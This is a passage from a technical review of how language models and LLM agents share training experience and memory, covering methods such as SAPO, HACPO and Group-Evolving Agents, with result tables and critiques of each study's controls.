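In LUFFY, the learner uses attempts from a stronger model that has finished training. In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) instead had eight models learn from each other while all were still training. The models were copies of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, and each trained separately. The tasks included arithmetic, logic, calendar puzzles and short computer programs, each with an automatic checker.

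In their method, SAPO, every model does the following in each round:

1. It draws some questions and writes eight attempts at each.
2. It sends the questions, correct answers and attempts to the other models as plain text.
3. It discards other models' attempts with zero advantage and picks at random from the rest.
4. It combines the borrowed attempts with its own and applies GRPO to all of them.

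The learner trains on the borrowed text as if it had generated the text itself, however unlikely it was to do so, and doesn't use importance weights. This was probably less risky here than it would be with text from a different source, because the models started out identical.

Each model trained on eight questions per round, while Amico and colleagues varied how many came with borrowed attempts. The total reward adds up all eight models' rewards over 2,000 rounds:

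| Questions with own attempts | Questions with borrowed attempts | Total reward | Change from no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 | – |
| 6 | 2 | 854 | +52% |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 | +95% |
| 2 | 6 | 946 | +68% |

The models did best with an equal mix of their own and borrowed attempts. When three quarters were borrowed, they still did much better than without sharing, but their performance swung up and down as they learned and then forgot. Amico and colleagues suggest that weaker models' answers held back the stronger ones, and that the quality of the shared pool fell because each model contributed less. The seven other models offered attempts at 28 questions per round in the equal mix, but only 14 when three quarters were borrowed.

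The comparison overstates the benefit of sharing because only borrowed attempts went through the filter. Suppose a quarter of all questions produce a mixture of right and wrong attempts. A model without sharing can then learn from two of its eight questions, while a model in the equal mix can learn from five, one of its own four and all four borrowed ones. Part of the gain may therefore come from having more useful training data, regardless of which model wrote it. However, the sharing models in the equal mix wrote only half as many attempts as the models that worked alone.

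The filter also measures usefulness by the source's results, just as SUPER selects experience by the sender's error. If the source gets all eight attempts right, they have zero advantage and are discarded, even if the receiver could never have solved the question itself. LUFFY avoids this by comparing the borrowed solution with the learner's own attempts.

In a larger public trial, thousands of volunteers trained various models on their own computers, and the models sampled borrowed attempts at random, without a filter. The half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models still did significantly better than isolated ones after about 175 rounds, so filtering cannot explain that gain. Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters did no better with sharing. Amico and colleagues think a filter might have helped the Qwen3 models, but they did not test this.

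### When the models differ

Work in 2026 has moved on to models of different sizes and families, where training a model on another's attempts as if they were its own usually does harm. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of sharing between two Qwen models, one specialised in maths and the other more general.

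In the most direct version, each model trained on all of the other's attempts. This sometimes helped the stronger model but harmed the weaker one, and lowered their average accuracy. Importance weights are hard to compute here because the models may use different tokens. Liu and colleagues add up the source's log-probabilities for each word and divide the total equally among the learner's tokens for that word. For example, if the total is −3 and the learner uses two tokens for the word, each token gets −1.5. This is an approximation, and the weights can still vary widely.

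In another version, the models shared only their rewards. Each trained on its own attempts but scored them partly against the other's success. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was usually at least as high as without sharing. But a model that had never solved a question had no correct solution to learn from.

The best version passed on a solution only if all the learner's attempts had failed and the other model had succeeded. The learner then copied a randomly chosen correct solution while continuing its normal training. This added less than 1% to the work of generating attempts. Liu and colleagues ran each method once in this comparison, so the ranking is tentative. The rule resembles the focused sharing of Souza and colleagues, in which the receiver requests the experience it lacks.

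*More Than One Teacher* (2025) uses a similar rule with several stronger models as teachers. The learner replaces some of its wrong attempts with teachers' solutions only when it is earning little reward. When it always replaced wrong attempts, its answers became nearly twice as long but no more accurate. The learner prefers solutions that it can follow, whereas Price and Boutilier's observer chose the mentor with the highest expected value.

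### The best-controlled result

*Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* provides the strongest evidence that different models can improve each other. Its method, HACPO, trains each model on all the models' attempts and corrects for differences in their ability.

Suppose a strong model solves 60% of the questions and a weak one 30%. A plain average of their rewards gives a baseline of 0.45, so the weak model's attempts score below the baseline on average and the strong model's score above it. When HACPO trains the weak model, it multiplies the strong model's rewards by 0.3/0.6 before averaging, which makes the baseline 0.3. When it trains the strong model, it doubles the weak model's rewards, which makes the baseline 0.6.

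HACPO also gives more influence to attempts from stronger models. It multiplies the advantage by 0.6/0.3 = 2 when the weak model learns from the strong one, and by 0.5 when the strong model learns from the weak one. Finally, HACPO limits the importance weights of borrowed attempts and tightens the limit during each round of updates. Without a limit, training became severely unstable.

The experiments compared HACPO with solo training, solo training on twice as many attempts, and sharing without these corrections. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths tests for two pairs of models:

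| Model | Before training | Alone | Alone, twice the attempts | Uncorrected sharing | HACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5% | 68.4% | 69.1% | 58.3% | 75.5% |
| Its partner, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 78.9% | 79.9% | 79.9% | 69.1% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.8% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 42.5% | 49.3% |
| Its partner, Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.2% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 52.6% | 60.1% |

Uncorrected sharing was worse than training alone in every case, and it left the first two models worse than they had been before training. HACPO beat the version with twice as many solo attempts, so more data doesn't explain its advantage. But the solo method in the table was not always the best available. Ordinary GRPO brought Qwen3-4B to 71.7%, which reduces HACPO's lead on that model from 6.4 points to 3.8.

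Across these four models and a third pair from different families, the reported gain over double solo training averages 3.6 percentage points. The 39.0% average reported for Llama3.2-3B looks wrong, because its seven listed scores average 37.2%. Using that figure would reduce the overall gain to 3.3 points. The advantage over ordinary solo training held in five repeated runs with the 1.7B and 4B pair. In a group of three models from different families, each scored 1.6 to 1.9 points higher than with solo training that used three times as many attempts.

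The stronger models also improved, although their partners were weaker. In the analysis of the 1.7B and 4B pair, the smaller model had the higher success rate on 8.4% of the problems, so the larger model could learn from its attempts. Continuing to train both models also mattered, since the smaller model reached only 45.2% with a frozen partner, less than it had reached alone.

### Sharing notes without training the model

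All these methods change the learner's parameters. Agents built on language models can also share experience as text that they read in their prompts. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, distinguishes experience kept as text from experience trained into a model. Text is easy to inspect and delete, and it works even if the agent cannot change its model. But it takes up space in the prompt and helps only while it is there. Some systems combine the two by collecting experience as text and periodically training the model on it.

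The shared store in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) is the closest equivalent to a replay buffer. Some agents save complete records of their attempts, and others retrieve them when they face a new task. No learning rule runs on these records, so the retrieving agent has to work out from the text what applies to its situation.

*CORAL* (2026) compared four agents that exchanged notes and reusable skills with four that worked separately. On three difficult optimisation tasks, the agents that shared did better than the best of the separate agents. Since both groups had four agents, running more agents can't explain the difference. In a separate test with one agent, removing its notes and skills increased the running time of its best program from 1,350 to 1,601 processor cycles.

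Sharing can help simply by preventing repeated work. When *AutoScientists* (2026) cut off all communication among six agents improving a training program, five of them found the same first improvement. They spent about a third of their budget on duplicates.

Agents can also use shared experience to rewrite the software around the model. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), coding agents change their own tools and working procedures while the underlying models stay fixed. The system picks two agents that perform well and solve different problems, then pools their past code changes, records of failed tasks and test results. Each agent reads the whole pool, proposes changes to its own code and produces a new version, which the system adds to its archive if it works.

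After the system with sharing had produced 60 new agents, its best agent solved 71.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software. A system in which each agent learned only from its own history reached 56.7% with the same number of agents and at similar cost. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, the system with sharing scored 88.3% after 40 new agents, compared with 68.3% without sharing. The best sharing agent for SWE-bench combined eight of nine important tool improvements, while the best agent without sharing had five. The improvements it lacked had also appeared in the system without sharing, but in separate lines of descent.

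These gains are larger than HACPO's, but the controls are weaker. The sharing system also selected its parents in pairs, so sharing may not account for the whole difference. The SWE-bench scores may also come from different sets of problems. Weng and colleagues tested most agents on 60 problems and only the best on all 500. The lower score, 56.7%, matches 34 out of 60 but no whole number out of 500. If it comes from the smaller set, its standard error is about 6 points.

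Sharing more text can make agents perform worse. *CoMem* (2026) reports that a team of agents solved 67.78% of a set of planning tasks without memory, but only 59.53% with one existing form of shared memory and 52.80% with another. It attributes such losses to unchecked records of failed attempts and to agents becoming too alike. Its method, which separates individual from collective memory, raised success by an average of 4.70 percentage points on the planning tasks and 8.02 on simulated household tasks.

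*MemCo* (2026) also keeps facts about a particular environment with the agent that found them. It shares only records that seem reusable, and matches them to the receiver's goal, progress and available actions. This matching addresses a problem in Price and Boutilier's work, where the observer could waste time on a mentor's action it could not take.

Records can also keep a group working on the same ideas for too long. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), teams periodically discarded their conversations and search history and kept only their best solution so far. Teams that both communicated and discarded their history did best on all four tasks, and beat agents working in parallel by up to 15% on the same budget.
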